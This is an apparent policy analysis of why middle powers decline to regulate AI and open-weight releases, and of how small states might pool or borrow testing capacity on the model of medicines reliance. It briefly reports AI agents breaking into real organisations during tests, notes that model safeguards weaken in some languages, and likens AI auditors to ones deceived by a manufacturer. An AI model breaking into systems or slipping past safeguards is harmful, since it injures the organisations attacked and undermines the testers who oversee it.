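Public statements are imperfect evidence of governments' motives, since ministers would rather talk about growth than admit that they lack expertise. But the statements show which reasons governments consider acceptable to give in public. The table lists the reasons seven countries gave for holding back on AI rules in general. Canada's come from remarks by its AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Kenya's from the position of a Senate committee. None of the statements is specifically about open weights.

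| Country and occasion | Growth or innovation | Limited reach abroad | Lack of expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: technology secretary's speech, April 2026, and Cabinet Office statement, September 2026 | Yes, in the speech | Yes, in the statement | No |
| Japan: government papers on the AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| India: AI governance guidelines, November 2025 | Yes | No | No |
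| Australia: National AI Plan, December 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Canada: minister's remarks, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chile: minister's evidence to the Senate, May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya: Senate committee, October 2026 | Yes | No | No |

All seven cite growth or innovation, two cite limited reach, and none cites a shortage of people who can test models.

Japan's government justified its Act by saying that the country was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were uneasy about it. The Act lets officials investigate harm and issue guidance but contains no fines, and it leaves most risks to criminal law and existing sector rules. India's guidelines include a principle that favours innovation over restraint, and they conclude that existing law can handle many of the risks for now. Australia's plan also relies on existing laws and regulators.

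Solomon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints. A Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said the country prefers sector rules because it prioritises commercialisation, and didn't expect a general AI law. The expert also said the voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it. Canada's 2026 strategy, AI for All, commits the government to expanding its institute but places no duty on developers.

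In April, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke about backing British AI companies and welcoming inward investment, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*. The clearest statement of the capacity explanation came in September, when the government rejected a proposal from peers for a "kill switch", a last-resort power to shut down an AI system in an emergency. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". This argument is about the UK's limited reach rather than a lack of expertise, since the government's institute is among the best in the world.

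The EU's negotiations help test the industry explanation because every member state would rely on the same enforcement body. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, which were building large models and hoping to compete with American companies. Italy had no comparable company, so the industry explanation doesn't fit perfectly, but differences in regulatory capacity can't explain the split between member states.

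The industry explanation fits Kenya and South Korea less well. Kenya's bill met resistance over local innovation, but it was drafted in a country eager for technology investment. South Korea legislated despite having several developers of its own. But its compute threshold is probably too high to cover them, so most of the burden falls on foreign companies, which is what a government protecting its own industry would choose.

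### American pressure

Governments have good reason to fear retaliation from Washington. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In February 2025, British newspapers reported that ministers were delaying their AI bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration. A legal duty on model developers would fall mostly on American companies and might provoke the same reaction.

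Brazil offers a partial test. On 15 July 2026 the US Trade Representative announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry into the country's digital trade and payment services. The announcement didn't mention a separate bill that would give Brazil's competition authority new powers over the largest technology platforms, but a week later 20 Republican members of Congress asked for that bill to be included in trade talks (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote*, 2026). The lower house passed it anyway on 3 December, and it still needs the Senate's approval (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026).

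The platform bill reached the lower house six months after the AI bill and has overtaken it. The same deputies, facing the same threat of tariffs, voted for the bill that had drawn more direct American opposition. The finance ministry also supported the platform bill, estimating that stronger digital competition could be worth up to 0.4% of GDP a year. Nobody has offered a similar estimate for testing AI models. American pressure may slow the AI bill too, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive in Brazil.

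Fear of losing access to American models is harder to separate from lack of capacity, because an institute that can't get the models can't test them. In 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration stopped testing bodies outside the US, including Britain's AISI, from examining new American models, and on 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI had resumed testing, starting with models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain lost access without having imposed any duties on developers, so restraint evidently doesn't guarantee access.

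Later in October the British government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. A government mainly concerned with keeping Washington happy would be unlikely to propose this just after access had been restored. But the clause is only a proposal, and ministers may have expected that a power they rarely used would cause little trouble.

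American pressure also fails to explain why governments tolerate Chinese open-weight models, since Washington would probably welcome foreign restrictions on DeepSeek or Kimi K3. Australia and Taiwan were willing to act against a Chinese company when they banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, but they left the weights available to everyone else. Fear of China could play a part, as could the number of local products built on Chinese models. Copies of American and Chinese weights are equally hard to recall, which favours the capacity explanation.

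### Whether open models seem dangerous enough

In 2024 the United States had more testers than any middle power, and legal power over the companies and the main hosting site, but it chose not to restrict open weights. That July, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that there was too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions, and recommended monitoring. Lack of capacity can't have been the main reason, although the agency did want the government to build more expertise. A middle power that agreed with the agency's reasoning would not have restricted open weights either, whatever its own capacity.

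Some governments do appear to agree. Lincolao expressed doubt by distinguishing concrete harm from theoretical risk, and Singapore's ministry described Claude Mythos Preview as one more step on a continuum. India's guidelines base their conclusion about new laws on current risks, so that conclusion could change if the risks do.

If doubt explains the policy, alarming events should change it, and in Britain they have started to. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from American companies broke into real organisations during tests. In September, a senior Anthropic researcher wrote that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, defined by its capacity to seriously damage national security. The bill was unlikely to progress without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The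 Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Ministers moved more slowly. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies that if they could not control the risks, "do not release the system". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* also quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who objected that the announcement gave regulators no new powers and placed no obligations on developers. The government proposed a clause on inspecting companies soon afterwards. AISI had not become much more expert between September, when the government rejected a kill switch, and October, when it sought these powers, so the change is easier to explain by political alarm than by increased capacity.

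The incidents involved closed models, however, so they are weak evidence of how governments judge open ones. A minister alarmed by them can demand better containment from OpenAI or Anthropic without concluding that anyone should stop publishing weights.

### A gap in authority

Schwab and colleagues write that the gap outside the EU is "in authority rather than in capability". Their survey supports the point about authority but not the one about capability, because it records legal powers and not skills. Japan's part-time staff and the lack of any evaluation body in nine jurisdictions suggest that capability is also limited in many places.

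A state can also lack authority in two ways. Its institute may not have the power to demand documents or fine a company, but the legislature can grant that power by passing a statute. If it hasn't done so in three years, the most likely reason is that it didn't want to, so this kind of shortage is mostly evidence of a choice. The state may also lack authority outside its borders, which is a real limit on what it can do, since no statute lets British officials seize a server in California.

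Another finding suggests that the policy is a choice. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have defined general-purpose AI, or something close to it, in at least one document, but only five binding instruments contain such a definition. Officials in most of these countries know what the category is and have decided not to attach duties to it. Only the EU and South Korea tie a duty to a property of the model, such as the computing power used in training.

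The survey can't show how much industrial ambition influenced those decisions because it covers only rules about risk. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that, for many governments, securing a share of AI's benefits through computing power, skills and domestic industry is the more pressing part of AI policy. Testing the link would require comparing each country's rules with its subsidies and AI companies, and twenty deliberately chosen jurisdictions would be a small sample for that.

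### Which came first

A shortage of testers can be a result of a government's policy as well as a cause of it, and a simple comparison shows what would separate the two. Suppose a government restricts releases only if

*p* × *B* > *G* + *K*

where *p* is the chance that the restriction works, *B* the harm it would then prevent, *G* what the country loses in growth, trade or access to models, and *K* the cost of the officials who run it. The industry and Washington explanations make *G* large, and doubt about the danger makes *B* small. Lack of capacity can mean a high *K*, if testers are scarce, or a low *p*, if the developer is out of reach and copies can't be recalled.

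Suppose that in a rich country *p* is 10%, *B* is $200 million, *G* is $50 million and *K* is $5.3 million, the annual cost of the licensing office estimated earlier. The expected benefit is $20 million and the cost is $55.3 million, so the country does nothing. With free testers, the cost would still be $50 million and the decision wouldn't change. Raising *p* to 30% would change the decision, because the expected benefit would rise to $60 million.

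Suppose a smaller country has the same *p*, but *B* is $40 million, *G* is $2 million and *K* is $3 million, the budget of the smaller office. Restricting would then have a benefit of $4 million and a cost of $5 million. Free testers would cut the cost to $2 million, making restriction worthwhile. All the figures except the two office budgets are invented, but the example shows that a shortage of testers can determine a small country's decision and barely affect a rich one's.

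The clearest way around this circularity is to look at a government that acquired testers for some other reason, and Britain comes closest. It built AISI to understand the technology and inform ministers, so it had already paid most of *K*. In three years it has still placed no duty on model developers, so a lack of expertise can't be what held it back. The Cabinet Office's explanation in September was about *p*, while Kendall's speech in April was about *G*. The clause proposed in October, as Smith describes it, would give ministers the legal power to inspect and test, which AISI lacks. It would not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

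## Whether small regulators can borrow or pool capacity

Britain has promised AISI well over £100 million. Few middle powers will match that, but they may not need to. Small countries license thousands of foreign medicines without running their own trials of each one, largely by using work that other regulators have already done.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance defines regulatory reliance as giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while staying responsible for one's own decision. It distinguishes reliance from recognition, where a regulator accepts the other authority's decision.

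### How Singapore licenses a foreign medicine

Singapore's Health Sciences Authority does a full evaluation only if no other regulator has approved the drug. Its shortest route works like this:

1. The company wins approval from at least two of five reference regulators (Australia, Canada, the EU, the UK and the US).
2. It applies in Singapore and names one of them as the main reference.
3. It hands over that regulator's full assessment report, including the parts the public can't see, and declares that the product is the same.
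4. The Authority checks the match and considers whether Singapore's patients or medical practice call for different conditions.
5. It makes its own decision, which it can enforce against the local licence holder and importers.

The Authority aims to finish in 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full evaluation. Swiss law has a similar shortcut for medicines already approved in countries with equivalent controls.

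The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK also share work at an earlier stage, through the Access Consortium. A company files the same application in several of these countries and the regulators divide the review, so one might assess the clinical trials while another assesses the manufacturing. They comment on each other's reports, then each makes its own decision. The five countries together have about 150 million people, so a joint review gives companies a reason to apply there sooner.

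### The same conditions applied to Kimi K3

Relying on another regulator's review works because a company applies for approval, officials can stop an unlicensed product at the border, and a trusted regulator has already examined the same product. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, fits these conditions poorly.

A drug maker that wants to sell in a country applies to its regulator and brings another regulator's report. Moonshot needed no foreign country's permission to publish K3, so a licensing office in Singapore would have to start the review itself and ask foreign evaluators for reports, which the evaluators might have to keep confidential. A local company could collect the evidence in the developer's place. If Singapore let banks use only models that a recognised institute had tested, a bank that wanted K3 would have a reason to do this. But that rule would restrict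 banks' use of K3 without restricting its release.

Border controls matter for medicines, even though customs officers won't catch every parcel, because a patient who smuggles in tablets will run out and have to smuggle in more. K3 doesn't run out, so it only has to be smuggled in once.

K3 also lacks a lead regulator. The closest substitute is the preliminary assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, which covered hacking and reached no decision on whether Moonshot should publish the weights. The choice of lead regulator matters even in medicine. In June 2021 the American regulator approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside advisers, and six months later the European regulator refused it. Countries relying on different regulators would have reached opposite decisions, which is a good argument for Singapore's insistence on two approvals.

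An official can confirm in seconds that two copies of a published model are identical, whereas checking medicine tablets takes a laboratory. But this check covers only exact copies of the original file, and a regulator would worry most about versions that other people have altered.

Waiting for another country's assessment also works less well for model weights than for drugs. Switzerland can wait for the American decision on a drug and still make its own, because American approval doesn't put the drug in Swiss pharmacies. But once one country allows a developer to publish a model's weights, people everywhere can download them, and a regulator that waited for that country's assessment would be deciding about a file its citizens already had.

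Closed models come much closer to meeting the conditions. OpenAI wants Singaporean customers, can withhold its service from a country, and lets AISI test some models before release. But closed models still lack an approval, because AISI reports what a model can do and doesn't decide whether anyone may sell it.

Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to borrow or pool capacity for AI. Each supplies only some of what a small state lacks:

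| Arrangement | Expertise | Authority | Leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint tests by national institutes | Yes, mostly about methods | No | No |
| Hired experts | Yes | No, the buyer must already have it | No |
| Accredited private auditors | Yes, if developers admit them | Only if a law requires the audit | Only if the law shuts out unaudited models |
| Another country's threshold or findings | Yes, cheaply | Only through a domestic law | No |
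| Combined market access | No | Each member needs its own law | Yes, over developers that sell there |
| Tiered release rules | They need it | They need it | No |

### Ten institutes testing together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links official testing bodies in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members renamed it in December 2025 and made the UK coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

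In the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, and looked at how small differences in method affected the scores. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language, as did the reliability of the AI systems used to grade the answers. A Kenyan regulator couldn't have learned this from an English-only test done in London, so pooling can produce knowledge that even a strong institute wouldn't produce alone.

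The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and another covered hacking. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants focused more on how to test agents than on how the models scored. In 2026 the Singaporean and Korean institutes agreed on the main features of the agent and the scoring criteria, but each built its own test environment to find out whether that would change the findings, which a country needs to know if it wants to rely on another's scores.

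The network published its first best-practice guidance at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Better methods help every member, and an institute with few staff learns a lot by running the same tests as AISI. But a licensing body needs a finding about a particular model, preferably before release, and that wasn't the purpose of these exercises.

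### Experts for hire

The EU AI Office buys some of the expertise it lacks, and in 2025 it invited bids for work worth about €9 million. Five lots covered systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider harms to society. A sixth was for software to test AI agents. The same sum would fund about two years of the licensing office costed earlier, which tests only for hacking.

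The same contractors would be less useful to Australia's institute, which couldn't make a developer hand over a model. An American contractor might get access to models that a foreign institute can't, but the developer would presumably control what the contractor could tell a foreign client.

A regulator that buys outside help also needs staff who can write the contract and recognise poor work. The same few organisations would be working for several governments, so one mistake could affect decisions in all of them.

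### Private auditors

A government could accredit evaluators instead of hiring them and make developers pay for their work, as many countries do with company auditors. Developers have already begun to accept outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some of them work inside their companies, and six American companies signed an accord at the White House that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

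The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for making evaluators credible. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on what they find. Each company should have several evaluators, with openness about how their conclusions differ. These conditions are reasonable, but companies can ignore them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between companies and evaluators, with no uniform rules and possible conflicts of interest. A government that accredited auditors could make the conditions mandatory, at least for auditors who wanted accreditation.

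Medical devices show how such a system can fail. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker, for more than a decade. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it. An AI auditor who checks a developer's procedures without testing the model could be deceived in the same way.

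Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about a model outside the test settings.

The US and China can't easily verify each other's AI, so Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that a country both trust, such as South Korea, Singapore or India, could gain influence by certifying it. Tran says the certifier wouldn't need to understand how a model works inside, since medicines regulators manage without a full causal explanation of a drug by using trials, phased approvals and monitoring. Tran is right that a full explanation isn't necessary, but trials and phased approvals work because nobody can lawfully sell the drug before it is approved, and a certifier in Singapore can't make a developer wait to release a model.

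### Using another country's threshold or findings

With a few lawyers and no testers, a small state could write another jurisdiction's classification into its own law. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Kenya, for example, could require any company offering a listed model to Kenyans to give the Kenyan regulator the same safety documents it gives the Commission.

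The choice of source matters because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. Adopting the EU's list would also let officials in Brussels set part of Kenyan policy. Medicines regulators usually address this problem by keeping the right to depart from decisions they rely on, but using that right takes someone who understands the decision well enough to disagree with it.

Developers don't have to share their EU documentation elsewhere unless a law like this requires it. Schwab and colleagues report an argument by Christoph (2026) that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers and the minimum to everyone else, because the expensive part is building the model. They contrast this with Iradukunda (2025), who argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code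 adopt them worldwide. The two claims are compatible, since Kenyans may well benefit from safeguards the EU demanded while their regulator sees none of the evidence that the safeguards work.

Britain and Canada have come closest to the language of medicines reliance. When they renewed their partnership in October 2026, they promised interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of AI security practices, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. The two governments will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada could learn a lot from AISI this way, but the text doesn't commit either government to act on the other's findings.

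A month later France launched the Paris Call, which several governments, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies endorsed. Its signatories promised to work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* This would help small regulators, but the repository would hold only non-sensitive information, whereas Singapore's medicines regulator gets the full report. The Call is also voluntary, and the opening line of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says that advanced AI should be "widely available to all", which offers little basis for restricting releases.

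### Combining markets

In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before deployment and independent audits. They also suggest shared test facilities and a common system for reporting incidents.

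Suppose a testing duty costs a developer $4 million a year and it earns $1 million in each of six countries. No country can make it comply alone, but together they can threaten $6 million of its revenue, so it should agree to the tests. If one country leaves, the remaining $5 million is still enough. If two leave, the remaining $4 million only equals the cost, so the developer has to win over just two members, perhaps by promising investment. Members also have a reason to leave without such an offer, because if the others hold firm and publish the results, a country outside the group gets the same information without risking its own access to the model.

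The EU deals with this problem by law. Malta can't opt out of the AI Act in return for a data centre, and the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models for all 27 members. Member states can also ask the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts to help with their own enforcement. For closed models, no other group of middle powers has pooled expertise, authority and leverage as completely. This depends on a common court and decades of shared institutions, which Japan, Brazil and South Africa don't have.

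Caribbean states use a less demanding form of pooling for medicines. A regional health agency reviews drugs that larger regulators have already approved and recommends them, and each government makes its own decision. On the earlier assumptions, an AI office that handles three applications a year costs about $3.0 million, so ten countries that each examined the same three models would spend about $30 million. If they shared one office and each kept two officials to make the legal decision, they would spend about $6.6 million in total, or $660,000 each. The shared office would still need either the developers' cooperation or legal powers from at least one member country that matters to them.

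Countries that combine their markets gain no leverage over a developer that earns nothing in any of them. Many developers of open weights also sell hosted access, so a group of countries might have some leverage over Moonshot. But the group would have to make its threat before Moonshot published the weights, and if Moonshot refused to wait even once, the weights would be public permanently.

Most middle powers also have little interest in regulating together and put innovation first, according to ECFR's *Capability club*, written before India's AI summit of February 2026. It proposes that they share research and computing power, starting with the EU's planned €20 billion of AI supercomputing centres. If the group ever built a frontier model, its members would gain authority over a leading developer. But they would also have a commercial interest in its releases, and no more control than before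 over other developers' releases.

The mood has changed somewhat since then. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that in September, 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the UK, which has the strongest testing institute, did not. Chatham House finds the statement promising but acknowledges that it is only a call to action.

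### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on demonstrated safety, because one company can now withhold a model as too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after little testing. The safety institutes would define risk thresholds and test methods. Developers could then make a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about a model's safety to evidence. AISI has helped to develop this approach. Özcan and colleagues would ideally put the rules into formal international standards, but they consider that process too slow.

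A shared standard would spare each country from inventing its own test and let institutes all answer the same question. It would not give them power over developers, and it works only if the institutes agree on the thresholds. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments and companies promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk and settle them at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The Paris summit produced no common approach to advanced AI. Its declaration had 64 signatories, but the US and the UK did not sign. It endorsed open-source AI for the public without separating advanced models from others, according to Özcan and colleagues.

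The institutes have different priorities. Özcan and colleagues note that Singapore's has concentrated on applications, while the UK's works on frontier risks, and conclude that the institutes need to cooperate more closely because anyone anywhere can download an open model. The institutes' different priorities make it harder to agree on a tier at which everyone would refuse publication.

### When the lead evaluator loses access

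Every arrangement for borrowing findings depends on a lead evaluator that can examine the models. In the autumn of 2026, the Trump administration briefly kept new American models from AISI because it wanted American authorities to review them first, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

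A country that relied on AISI would have lost its information when AISI did, even if it had no dispute with Washington. Narayan, the British AI minister, was confident that access would continue, but he said that those who rely on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Using two lead evaluators, as Singapore does for medicines, would help only if they were independent of each other, and for closed American models, AISI and its American counterpart both depend on the US government's consent.

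Open weights don't have this problem, since any institute can download them. The network could therefore jointly assess the next K3 whatever Washington decided, and warn defenders everywhere, but it couldn't stop the release.

Schwab and colleagues also cite a more general doubt from Chatham House, where Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful global coordination is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments, and institutions lack enforcement powers. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Hodes (2026), also cited by Schwab and colleagues, expects voluntary commitments to develop gradually, through practice, into shared assessments and market expectations that function like regulation.

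The events of 2026 are an early and imperfect test of both views. American AI agents broke into organisations in several countries, which is at least a small cross-border crisis. The September statement, the British-Canadian partnership and the Paris Call followed within months. All three appear voluntary from their published terms, which fits Hodes's view better. A larger crisis might produce more. If governments then turned to the institutes' network, its ten members would be used to testing together, but only one, the EU AI Office, can fine a developer.
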